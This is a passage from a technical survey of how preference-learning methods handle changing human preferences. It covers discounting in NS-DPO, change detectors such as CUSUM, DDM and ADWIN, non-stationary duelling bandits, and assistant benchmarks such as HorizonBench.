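This gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, every comparison from before the switch has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the newest ones. The method therefore used information that a developer would not have and the competing methods did not use. Ordinary DPO trained only on the data after the switch would have been a fairer baseline. The experiment with two reward models and a fixed factor of 0.95 is better evidence, since it used the same factor for all three dates.

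When the change from helpfulness to safety was gradual, NS-DPO led DPO by more than 10 points. Its lead depended on the discount factor, but it did better than DPO with both factors the researchers tried.

### When the newest answers mislead

In all of these experiments with drift, preferences moved from one state to another and stayed there, and the test used the final state. The newest labels were therefore always the right ones to follow. These experiments can show whether discounting follows a lasting change, but not whether it wrongly follows a temporary one.

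Suppose raters choose the blunt café answer 40 per cent of the time for 50 weeks, then 70 per cent of the time for two weeks because they are tired. An undiscounted average gives 41 per cent, and a factor of 0.95 gives 43 per cent. With a factor of 0.76, the two tired weeks have 42 per cent of the weight and the estimate is 53 per cent. A model trained on that estimate, with the same settings as before, would be blunt three quarters of the time. So the factor that suits a real change 20 weeks ago also makes two weeks of tiredness, or a batch of false labels, look like a new preference.

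Real answers can mislead in this way too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, predictions for unsteady participants worsened. A developer might take this as a reason to discount older answers, although fatigue probably explains part of the decline. With a discount factor of 0.95 per answer, the last 20 answers of a 60-answer session carry about two thirds of the weight, so the model would learn mainly from answers people gave when they were most tired.

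Discounting by date also causes a problem when raters change, because it favours whoever joined the pool recently, whether or not they resemble the assistant's users. If a developer hires a temporary team for one large project, that team's tastes will dominate until its data are old enough to be heavily discounted. Weighting by date can't correct this, because the dates don't show who made the comparisons.

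### Adapting the discount factor

Several methods try to avoid fixing the discount factor in advance. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a theoretical paper on sequential decisions, derives a best forgetting rate that depends on the variation budget. When the budget is unknown, it divides time into intervals, runs the learner in each with one of several candidate rates, and uses a second algorithm to learn which rate earns the most reward. Each candidate is twice the one before, so if the best rate lies between two candidates, the nearer one is wrong by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. By the random-walk formula above, that would raise the squared error by only 6 per cent. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) proposes the same approach for the length of a sliding window but leaves the detailed analysis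 to future work.

*Discounted Online Convex Optimization* instead seeks one algorithm with a guarantee for every discount factor in a continuous range. The discount factor $\lambda$ also affects how large a learner's steps should be. For a basic online algorithm, *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (2024) sets the step size in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, so lowering $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.95 more than doubles the step.

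These methods still apply one forgetting rate to everything, although people may change their minds about some things and not others. *PEARL* (2026) instead uses prediction errors to forget selectively. In one test, the drift was again simulated and permanent, with the rewards of three quarters of the users reversing over three rounds of training. Every method did much worse during the change. PEARL overtook a simpler "greedy" method in the fourth round and led by 3.6 points in the tenth, which its developers attribute to exploration during the change. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) replaces discounting with an estimate of hidden priorities that shift with context, an approach closer to the latent-state models of the previous section.

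A developer with a fixed archive could choose the factor by holding back the newest comparisons and checking which factor predicts them best. This would work for the steady rise in the café example, but tired raters can distort the result, as they can when choosing a bandwidth. After the fortnight when raters were tired, the check would lead the developer to choose the fastest forgetting just when the newest answers were least reliable. Adding comparisons from rested raters to the held-back set would reveal the mistake, but only if the developer had recorded how long each rater had been working.

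## Detecting that preferences have changed

Discounting removes old data at the same rate whether or not preferences have changed. With a change detector, the developer keeps old data until recent feedback differs from it by more than chance would explain. Most detectors look for a change point, a moment when the process generating the feedback changes abruptly. But feedback also changes when people are asked different questions, so the developer has to check whether answers to the same questions have changed.

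### New questions and new answers

Computer scientists use the term concept drift for any change over time in the data that a model has to predict. If $X$ is the input and $y$ the label, their joint probability has two parts:

$$p_t(X,y) = p_t(X)\;p_t(y \mid X)$$

Real drift is a change in $p(y \mid X)$, the distribution of labels that people give to the same input, while virtual drift is a change only in $p(X)$, the distribution of inputs.

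*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) illustrates the difference with the moderation of newspaper comments. Drift is real if new rules on hate speech make moderators reject comments they used to accept, and virtual if commenters find new targets and insults while the moderators' standards stay the same. The researchers trained one classifier on a German newspaper's comments from before November 2019 and another on equally many comments that included some from the following eight months, then tested both on those eight months. The classifier trained only on older comments had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.590, and the other scored 0.632. The gap grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.12 in March 2020, when words such as "corona" filled the comments. New vocabulary is the likely cause, but one can't tell from the scores alone whether moderators also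 became stricter.

In preference data, $X$ consists of the prompt and both answers, and $y$ is the choice, so real drift is preference drift. Virtual drift is easy to mistake for it. Suppose raters choose the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time for business plans and 30 per cent for personal troubles, and these rates never change. If business plans grow from a quarter of the prompts to three quarters, the overall share of blunt choices rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

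Prompts do shift in practice. LMArena runs a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. Its July 2025 data report, which covers about three months of votes, found a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding, and a decrease in mathematics, creative writing and instruction following. Instruction following fell largely because LMArena had replaced the language model that sorts prompts into categories with a more selective one. A developer who corrects for the mix of prompts therefore needs to label old and new prompts with the same classifier.

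During the same period, the website began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting, and it passed the winning answer on to two newly drawn models. About 30 per cent of votes came from these later rounds, and including them lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models. The drop was smaller when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. The scores therefore moved because the comparisons had changed. The estimated effects of style on votes stayed fairly stable.

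Comparisons also come to include answers from newer models, which can raise a reward model's loss even if it predicts every choice probability correctly. When two answers' scores differ by 2, the average loss of such a reward model is 0.37. If newer models write answers of more similar quality, so that the scores differ by only 0.5, the loss rises to 0.66. The recorded choice (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability is a better quantity to monitor because it averages zero in both cases. This correction fails if the reward model is wrong about the new answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this error among the common problems of preference data, because a newly trained model may write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

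LMArena makes scores from different dates comparable by fixing the score of one older model, Mixtral, at 1114. This can mislead in the same way as making the scores sum to zero, because if visitors grew tired of Mixtral's style, every other model's score would rise.

Some detectors examine only the input. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that learns what a training set looks like and flags texts that don't fit. One version, trained on reviews of insurance companies, distinguished them from news articles with about 95 per cent accuracy and from restaurant reviews with 82 per cent. These tests swapped whole datasets, which is a cruder change than a year's drift in prompts. The tool also wouldn't detect raters reversing all their answers to the same prompts, because it doesn't use the answers.

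### How the main detectors work

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up evidence for a particular change. If $p_0$ gives the probability of each choice before the change and $p_1$ the probability after it, the running total is

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right)$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. For a rise in the blunt share from 0.40 to 0.60, each blunt choice adds $\log 1.5$ and each cautious choice subtracts it, so the developer can simply count one step up or down. The total never falls below zero, which prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later change. The averages below follow from the theory of random walks, for a total that starts at zero.

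| Steps needed for an alarm | Comparisons between false alarms | Comparisons needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 40 |
| 15 | 6,500 | 65 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 90 |

Every extra five steps delays detection by about 25 comparisons and makes false alarms roughly eight times rarer. The test is much slower for changes smaller than the one it was built for. If the share rises only to 0.45, the 15-step version takes about 910 comparisons to detect the change.

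CUSUM suits a stream of answers to one anchor item. With many options, the developer has to monitor a set of Bradley-Terry scores. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) solves a related problem for complete records. The method divides the record into intervals, fits separate scores in each, and adds a penalty for every interval, so an extra interval is kept only if it improves the fit substantially. For a change of a given size, the number of comparisons needed between change points grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so ranking 40 answers instead of 20 takes about four times as much data.

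The drift detection method (DDM) monitors a model's error rate, such as the share of fresh labels that a reward model mispredicts. After $i$ comparisons, let $p_i$ be the error rate so far and $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$ its standard deviation. The method remembers the lowest values, $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, the documentation of a software library for data streams, the rules are

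$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i \ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{change: } p_i+s_i \ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

Suppose a reward model mispredicts 30 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, and its error rate then jumps to 40 per cent. The method gives a warning after about 185 more comparisons and raises an alarm after about 450. If the jump comes after 10,000 comparisons, the alarm takes about 1,030, because the new errors are averaged with a longer history. The method also misses changes that make the model more accurate. If 60 per cent of raters chose the cautious answer and now 90 per cent do, a model that predicts the cautious answer makes fewer errors than before.

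Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removes the need to choose a window length in advance. It keeps a window of recent data and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ too much, it drops the oldest data. For parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$ observations with values between 0 and 1, and an error setting $\delta$, the basic version allows a difference of up to

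$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\log\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

With 1,000 old comparisons averaging 0.40, new ones averaging 0.60 and $\delta=0.05$, the difference typically exceeds this limit after about 170 new comparisons. Detecting a rise to only 0.45 would require about 5,500 comparisons both before and after the change. The limit is strict because the method tests many splits. The window grows while answers are stable and shrinks after a change, so its average can also serve as the current estimate. A developer could apply the method to anchor items or to the differences between recorded choices and predicted probabilities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

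*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates a probability for each possible run length, the time since the last change point. At each step, a run either grows by one or ends. The probability that it ends is called the hazard, which is constant at $1/\lambda$ if changes come every $\lambda$ steps on average. The algorithm computes how well each run length predicted the new data, multiplies this by the probability of growing or ending, and rescales the results to sum to one.

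Suppose each step is a weekly batch of 50 comparisons, the developer expects a change every 50 weeks, and raters have chosen the blunt answer 40 per cent of the time over a long record. One week, they choose it 30 times. Under the old run, the probability of this result is 0.002. Under a new run, which starts with every share equally plausible, it is 0.02. The probability that a change has occurred is then 17 per cent, and it rises to 89 per cent after a second week with 30 blunt choices. As with the switching models described earlier, these probabilities would be lower if the developer expected changes less often.

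The developer could use the same method to monitor fitted feature weights, such as the effect of an answer's length on its chance of winning. A change in a weight indicates which quality people now value differently. But a single week's weight is a noisy estimate, as were the kidney study's weights from 60 answers. Adams and MacKay assume that the data within a run are independent draws from one distribution. They tested the method on drilling measurements, share prices and mining disasters, not on human judgements.

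| What the developer monitors | What can raise an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model loss on fresh labels | New prompts, closer or unfamiliar answers, changed preferences | Mixes virtual and real drift |
| Answers to anchor items | Changed answers to the same comparison | Covers only the topics of those items |
| Fitted feature weights | A changed effect of length, directness or another feature | Needs many comparisons per estimate |

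### The cost of certainty

A simple alternative to these detectors is to compare two batches of answers. The number of independent comparisons needed in each batch to detect a change from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With these values, detecting a shift from 0.40 to 0.60 takes about 95 comparisons per batch. Detecting a shift a quarter as large, from 0.40 to 0.45, takes about 1,530, roughly sixteen times as many.

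False alarms add up when a developer monitors many topics. Testing fifty topics every week at the 5 per cent level gives 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year, even if nobody's preferences change. Testing each topic at the 0.1 per cent level reduces this to about one every 20 weeks. Detecting the larger shift then takes 205 comparisons per batch, and detecting the smaller one takes about 3,330. Across all fifty topics, that is about 10,000 comparisons a week for the larger shift and 166,000 for the smaller one.

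These figures assume independent answers. If 100 correlated answers carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, as in the Kalman filter example, a test at the nominal 5 per cent level gives a false alarm about 33 per cent of the time. The fifty topics would then produce about 16 false alarms a week.

A detector can also raise several alarms for the same change. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts these repeats separately from alarms raised before the change, and chooses its settings to balance them against detection delay. Whatever its settings, a detector needs samples from both before and after a change, as *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) points out for systems that learn by trial and error.

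### Why slow drift escapes

In the example of a steady rise from 40 to 60 per cent over a year, the blunt share moves by less than 0.4 percentage points a week. Detecting this change by checking each week against the one before would take about 250,000 comparisons a week, while checking the last week against the first takes only 95 in each. A developer should therefore keep an old batch as a fixed reference. If the reference is always last week's data, each small change looks like chance and then becomes part of the next reference.

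Even with a fixed reference, detection is late. Halfway through the year the share has risen by 10 points, but comparing two batches of 95 has only a 28 per cent chance of detecting the change. The CUSUM test described above would also be slow, because its total tends to rise only once the share passes 50 per cent, in the middle of the year.

A longer gap between batches also leaves more time for prompts, models, raters and instructions to change.

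### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm on anchor items is evidence of real drift, but real drift can come from tired raters or rater turnover as well as changed values. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives an example where values could hardly matter, from a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 pictures with an average accuracy of 94.9 per cent. One worker improved over the first pictures, was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The paper selected this worker as a clear case of drift, so the example does not show how common such patterns are. A detector could still raise an alarm on this worker's labels, even though the correct answers never changed.

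Finding the cause of a change takes information that preference datasets often lack. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets typically contain prompts, answers and choices, often with dates, but do not reliably identify the raters. Records of workload, breaks, time on task and what raters had seen earlier are usually missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful conditions shift many raters' choices in the same direction, so averaging across raters would not remove the effect. They propose an audit to test this but have not yet collected data.

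### Detectors built for human feedback

Few detectors have been designed for human feedback. The recent ones are mostly for assistants that learn one user's preferences, and they do not monitor the pooled comparisons used to train reward models.

*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) keeps a sliding-window average and an exponentially discounted average of a user's behaviour, and treats the gap between them as a sign of change. If their memory lengths match, as in the previous section's comparison, the two averages differ after an abrupt change but stay equal during a long, steady drift. *SPRInG* (2026) compares an interaction's probability under a general language model with its probability under the version adapted to the user, and retrains on the most novel interactions. This is meant to separate real drift from noise, though a single unusual request may also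 look novel.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tries to identify why a new statement conflicts with a recorded preference. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed explanations, and then reads that the user wants short summaries. The user may have changed their mind, want brevity only in certain meetings, or be joking, or the statement may come from a planted document. CAPTURE estimates which explanation fits the user's history. It can revise the old preference, limit it to one context, hold the new claim until something confirms it, or ask the user, which it is set to do at most once in twelve interactions.

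In simulated conversations with 132 real changes of preference, CAPTURE accepted 83.5 per cent of the changes. It wrongly recorded a new preference in 8.9 per cent of cases involving jokes, typing errors or weak evidence. A system that favoured recent statements accepted 85.7 per cent of the real changes, but made the same mistake in 41.2 per cent of those cases.

Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit for rules that use only a statement's source and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference. If false claims can match real changes in both, the rates of accepting false claims and rejecting real changes must add up to at least 100 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. Asking the user avoids this limit because the answer provides new information.

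These detectors are hard to test on real data because the test requires knowing when preferences actually changed. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on drift in text streams and found only one dataset with labelled drifts, which marked changes in sentiment during a football match.

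## Following changes while the system is in use

The detectors in the previous section analyse answers that a developer has already collected. An assistant in use has to serve people while it learns, and its choices affect what feedback it gets. If early feedback suggests that users prefer cautious answers and the assistant stops giving blunt ones, it gets no new feedback on blunt ones, even if users' preferences change.

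### Choosing two options and seeing one win

The duelling bandit is a standard mathematical model of this problem. In each round, the learner chooses two options, shows them to a person and observes only which one wins. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, allow the winning probabilities to change from round to round. Let $P_t(i,j)$ be the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ in round $t$, and let $i_t^*$ be the best option in that round. If the learner shows $a_t$ and $b_t$, its regret for the round is

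$$r_t = \tfrac12\big(P_t(i_t^*,a_t) + P_t(i_t^*,b_t) - 1\big)$$

Suppose raters choose the blunt café answer over the cautious one 60 per cent of the time. Showing the cautious answer twice adds 0.10 to the regret, and showing one of each adds 0.05. Showing the blunt answer twice adds nothing, because an option ties with itself, but it also provides no information. A round can add at most 0.5.

Dynamic regret adds up these losses, comparing the learner with the best choice at each moment. The older measure, static regret, compares it with a single option throughout. Suppose raters choose the blunt answer over the cautious one 40 per cent of the time for 50,000 rounds and 60 per cent for the next 50,000, while the learner shows the cautious answer twice each round. Compared with always showing the blunt answer, the learner gains 0.1 per round in the first half and loses 0.1 per round in the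 second, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 5,000, all from the second half.

Saha and Gupta's algorithm runs two copies of a learner, and each copy picks one of the two options compared in each round. A copy keeps a weight for every option and raises the weight of its pick when that pick wins. It also gives every option a tiny share of the total weight in each round, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly once it starts winning.

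With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the dynamic regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SKT} \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

$S$ is the number of times the preferences switch. $V_T$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any choice probability from one round to the next, so it plays the same role as the variation budget of NS-DPO. For 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the formulas give the following.

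| How preferences change | Switching formula | Variation formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 switches of 0.2 each | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| 500 switches of 0.2 each | 22,000 | 21,500 |
| A steady rise from 0.40 to 0.60 | Above the 50,000 maximum | 2,700 |

A hundred times as many switches cause ten times as much regret. The first formula does not help with the steady rise because the probability changes in every round, and each change counts as a switch. Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can achieve better rates in the worst case.

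The figures are useful for comparing rates but do not predict actual losses. For a guarantee that holds with 90 per cent probability, the logarithm in the switching bound is about 17. Even if the unknown constant is 1, this factor raises the bound for five switches to about 38,000, which is close to the maximum.

The algorithm's settings also depend on $S$, which a developer rarely knows. If $S$ is unknown, the guarantee weakens to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is 5,000 for 5 switches and 500,000 for 500 switches.

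### Adapting to an unknown number of changes

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes the need to know the number of changes. It also counts only changes of the best option, defined as the one that beats each of the others more than half the time. Suppose one answer always beats each of two others 55 per cent of the time, while those two swap places in every round. The preferences change 100,000 times in 100,000 rounds, but the learner should show the same answer throughout. Saha and Gupta's theorem can also use this smaller count, but only if the learner knows it in advance.

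ANACONDA keeps a set of good options and shows random pairs from it. It drops an option that has lost too heavily to another over some stretch of rounds. Since a dropped option may later become the best, the algorithm brings all the options back for trials at random times, with longer trials less frequent. If it has dropped every option, the best one has almost certainly changed, so it starts again with a full set. This flexibility comes with a larger regret bound, of order $K\sqrt{(S+1)T}$, where $S$ now counts changes of the best option. For ten options and five changes, this is about 7,700, compared with 2,200 for an algorithm that knows the number of changes.

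Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner can ignore changes of the best option that are too brief or too slight to matter. They count an option's shortfall as significant if its total shortfall from the best options over a stretch of $n$ rounds reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$, where $K$ is the number of options. A significant shift occurs once every option has had a significant shortfall over some stretch since the last significant shift, so that no option is safe to show throughout that period.

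With ten options, if the blunt answer starts to beat the cautious one 60 per cent of the time, the cautious answer falls short by 0.1 per round. Its total shortfall reaches the threshold after 1,000 rounds, because $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = \sqrt{10 \times 1{,}000}$. If raters return to their old preference before then, the cautious answer has stayed safe and the episode does not count.

Suk and Agarwal prove that tracking only significant shifts is sometimes impossible. In their example, a coin toss in each round sets the preferences among three options. On heads, A always beats C, while A beats B and B beats C only slightly more than half the time. On tails, all of these preferences reverse. B is nearly as good as the best option in every round, so it is safe to choose and no significant shift ever happens. But averaged over the coin tosses, each option wins half its comparisons with each of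 the others, and the results would look the same if A were the safe option. For any learner, some arrangement of the labels therefore leads to regret of at least $T/8$, or 12,500 in 100,000 rounds.

This obstacle disappears when two conditions hold. If A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C must be at least as large as each of those two margins, and no larger than their sum. The coin-toss example breaks the second condition, because the margin of the certain win is larger than the sum of the two tiny margins. When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{K\tilde L T}$ without needing the number of significant shifts, $\tilde L$, as an input.

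The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. If A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, then A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.23 above one half, and A beats C with probability 0.38 above one half. Pooled feedback may not satisfy them, even if every person in the pool follows a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three equally large groups strongly hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two thirds of the time. No option beats all the others, so neither ANACONDA's guarantee nor Suk and Agarwal's applies.

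### Why an assistant needs corrections

An assistant that serves one user usually acts once instead of offering two options. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep written notes on each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes do not help, the assistant can ask a question before acting. If the assistant acts wrongly, the user can correct it.

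Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests for their favourite drink, and the favourite changes from Coke to Sprite halfway through. The assistant's notes list Coke, so the request seems clear and the assistant doesn't ask which drink the user wants. Without feedback after acting, it has the same records it would have if the user still wanted Coke, so it has no basis for behaving differently and makes 500 errors. With 10,000 requests, it would make 5,000. If the user can give feedback, they correct the first wrong Coke, and the assistant updates its notes after a single error.

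Liang and colleagues state this argument as a proposition. If requests always look clear to the assistant and preferences can switch, the number of errors grows in proportion to $T$, the number of requests, for a policy that gets no feedback after acting, while it grows at most in proportion to the number of switches for a policy that updates after the first error following each switch.

The first half of the proposition depends on the assistant asking questions only when a request seems ambiguous. If it instead asked every 50 requests whether the user still likes Coke, each switch would cause fewer than 50 errors, even if the user never corrected anything. The assistant needs some new evidence after a change, which can come from a correction or from the answer to a periodic question.

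The second half assumes that corrections are always right. Suppose the user's preference stays the same for 1,000 requests, but the user mistakenly complains about 5 per cent of correct actions. The assistant would wrongly rewrite its notes almost 50 times and make at least one error after each rewrite, so errors would again grow in proportion to time.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users of a household robot and a shopping assistant. Language models played the users, while fixed rules judged the purchases. After a first round of learning, each user received a new set of preferences, and the assistants learned again. The table gives the assistants' success rates in a final test without feedback.

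| Assistant | Household robot | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory and questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Memory and corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 68.8% | 70.3% |

The robot that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory, because it seldom asked once it had notes, even though they were out of date. But in shopping, the question-only assistant succeeded twice as often as the one with no memory. So questions can help after a change if the assistant keeps asking them.

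### Learning from scores

Feedback after acting is less useful when it consists only of a score, which doesn't reveal what the user wanted instead. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, study this case with a system that summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. It represents review sentences by ten topics and keeps a weight for how much the shopper cares about each. The shopper gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the system subtracts a running average of earlier scores. If $\tilde f$ is the result, $z_k$ is topic $k$'s share of the summary and $\eta$ is the step size, the topic's weight changes from $w_k$ to

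$$w_k\,e^{\,\eta \tilde f z_k}$$

The system then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. For example, if a summary is 60 per cent about scent and scores 0.2 above average, a step size of 1 raises the weight of scent by about 13 per cent before rescaling.

In one experiment, a simulated shopper's interest moved gradually from one topic to another. The estimated weights lagged behind because feedback arrived only after each summary. When the system chose sentences partly at random, its estimate gradually moved to the new topic. The estimate recovered less well when the system always chose the sentences with the highest estimated value. Roy and colleagues suggest that random selection prevents the system from getting stuck on its early choices. For a similar reason, ANACONDA retries options it has dropped.

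A later shift would probably cause a longer lag, because the step size shrinks over time. The 400th score moves the weights only about half as far as the 100th. Roy and colleagues prove a regret bound for their updates that allows for changing preferences, but they point out that the bound does not guarantee that the estimated weights approach the true ones.

### Inferring a change from a life event

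Users may mention that something has happened in their lives without correcting an assistant or scoring its answers. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer a new preference from such a remark. Real conversations do not record when or why a preference changed, so the researchers generated the changes first and then the conversations.

The benchmark has 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations, averaging 4,300 turns. A graph links related preferences, such as diet with restaurant choices and plans for going out. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model writes an event and gives new values to two to five linked preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although the user may express them later.

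In one case, a restaurant owner asks for comfort after a break-up and says that she likes stories and imagery. Over the following months, her restaurant has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and the generator changes her preferred style to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is an inspiring story, which matches her earlier preference.

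Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often events should change preferences. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, including tastes in food and attitudes to risk. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

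The main analysis covers 470 experiences that had happened or were under way. The researchers counted an experience as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5 per cent of the experiences changed preferences (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9), and the ratings that moved shifted by 3.6 points on average. The result depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7 per cent with a threshold of two points and 6.6 per cent with a threshold of four.

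Some of these changes may only reflect people rating inconsistently. The calibration leaves out delayed and cancelled experiences, which could have shown how often ratings change this much without the experience. The participants may also be more like paid raters than like an assistant's users, since nearly all were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

### How the models scored

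HorizonBench has 4,245 questions, 59 per cent of them about changed preferences. Li and colleagues kept only the candidate questions, about 9 per cent, that five language models all answered wrongly without the conversation history. This filter removed questions whose wording gave away the answer, and it explains how a model can score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

| Model | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
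|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the best) | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% |

All 25 models did worse on questions about changed preferences than on questions about unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. The models also failed most of the questions about unchanged preferences, so most of the difficulty does not come from change.

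The wrong answers give more direct evidence that models stay with the earlier preference. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25 per cent would match the earlier preference. The average was 29.2 per cent, and every model tested exceeded 25 per cent. However, the excess comes mainly from the questions generated by OpenAI's o3, for which the share was 38.2 per cent. The other questions, more than three quarters of the total, show almost no average excess, with shares of 25.7 per cent for those generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent for those generated by Gemini 3 Flash.

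A smaller test with two newer models provides stronger evidence. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers kept only the past conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later expression of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27 per cent correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent, no better than with the full history. More than half of each model's wrong answers matched the old preference (76 of 146 for Astra and 47 of 84 for Argon). Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores to 49 and 69 per cent. Since the models already had all the relevant conversations, part of their difficulty was inferring the change.

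This also explains why search tools did not help. When a keyword search selected ten turns from the history, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52 to 42 per cent. The search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 per cent of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have included it for 22.1 per cent. A remark about a new job shares few words with a question about how to phrase advice. Asking Astra and Argon to take notes on changed preferences and answer from those notes lowered their scores further, to 21.5 and 42 per cent.

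People found the changes easier to infer than the models did. For each of 60 questions, three annotators who knew the earlier preference read the life-event conversation and chose among the five possible values. The majority choice matched the intended value on 87 per cent of the questions. The annotators had a simpler task than the models, because they knew which preference was at issue and did not have to judge complete replies.

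### When the latest preference is the wrong target

All of these works treat the latest preference as the right target. Even if it should take priority over earlier ones, a learner can go wrong by assuming that the newest evidence reveals it, or that it will still apply at the next request.

A learner reduces its dynamic regret by following every change, including temporary ones. In the earlier example of tired raters, the share who choose the blunt answer jumps from 40 to 70 per cent for two weeks. The blunt answer counts as the best option during those weeks, and each round in which the learner shows only the cautious answer adds 0.2 to its regret.

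Counting only significant shifts avoids this in a system that collects little feedback. With ten options, a shortfall of 0.2 per comparison takes 250 comparisons to become significant, and a system that collects 20 a week would have only 40 after two weeks. But a system that collects 1,000 a week would reach 250 within two days. So whether the same two weeks of tiredness count as noise or as a significant shift can depend on how much feedback the system collects.

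The newest statement may also apply only in certain circumstances. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an assistant learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. If the assistant replaced "Coke" with "tea" in its notes, it would bring the wrong drink the next time she was wide awake. The assistant avoids this because Kate states the condition, but people often leave such conditions out.

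The restaurant owner in HorizonBench may be a similar case. She liked stories after a break-up and supposedly wants a plan before a debate. Many people would want both in those situations without their preferences having changed. An assistant that had learned to replace the old style with the new one might give her a plan after her next break-up, when she may still want stories.

An assistant that revised a preference after every life event would also make many errors. In the human study, 17.5 per cent of experiences counted as changing preferences, and these moved an average of 2.6 of the six ratings by at least three points. The chance that an experience counted and moved a given rating that far was therefore about 8 per cent. This figure leaves out experiences that moved only one rating or all six, but an assistant that knew only that a life event had happened would usually do better to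 keep the old preference. HorizonBench's main measures show how often models keep an outdated preference, but not how often they drop a current one because of an irrelevant event. The tests of CAPTURE, described in the previous section, measured both kinds of error.

The human study could also help show which changes last. In later surveys, participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier experiences, but the calibration uses only the first two ratings. If a rating rises from 2 to 6 after a new experience and is back at 2 a month later, the calibration still counts this as a change of preference. An assistant that permanently adopted the new preference would be wrong for longer than one that ignored the change.

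## Training reward models on one preference dataset after another

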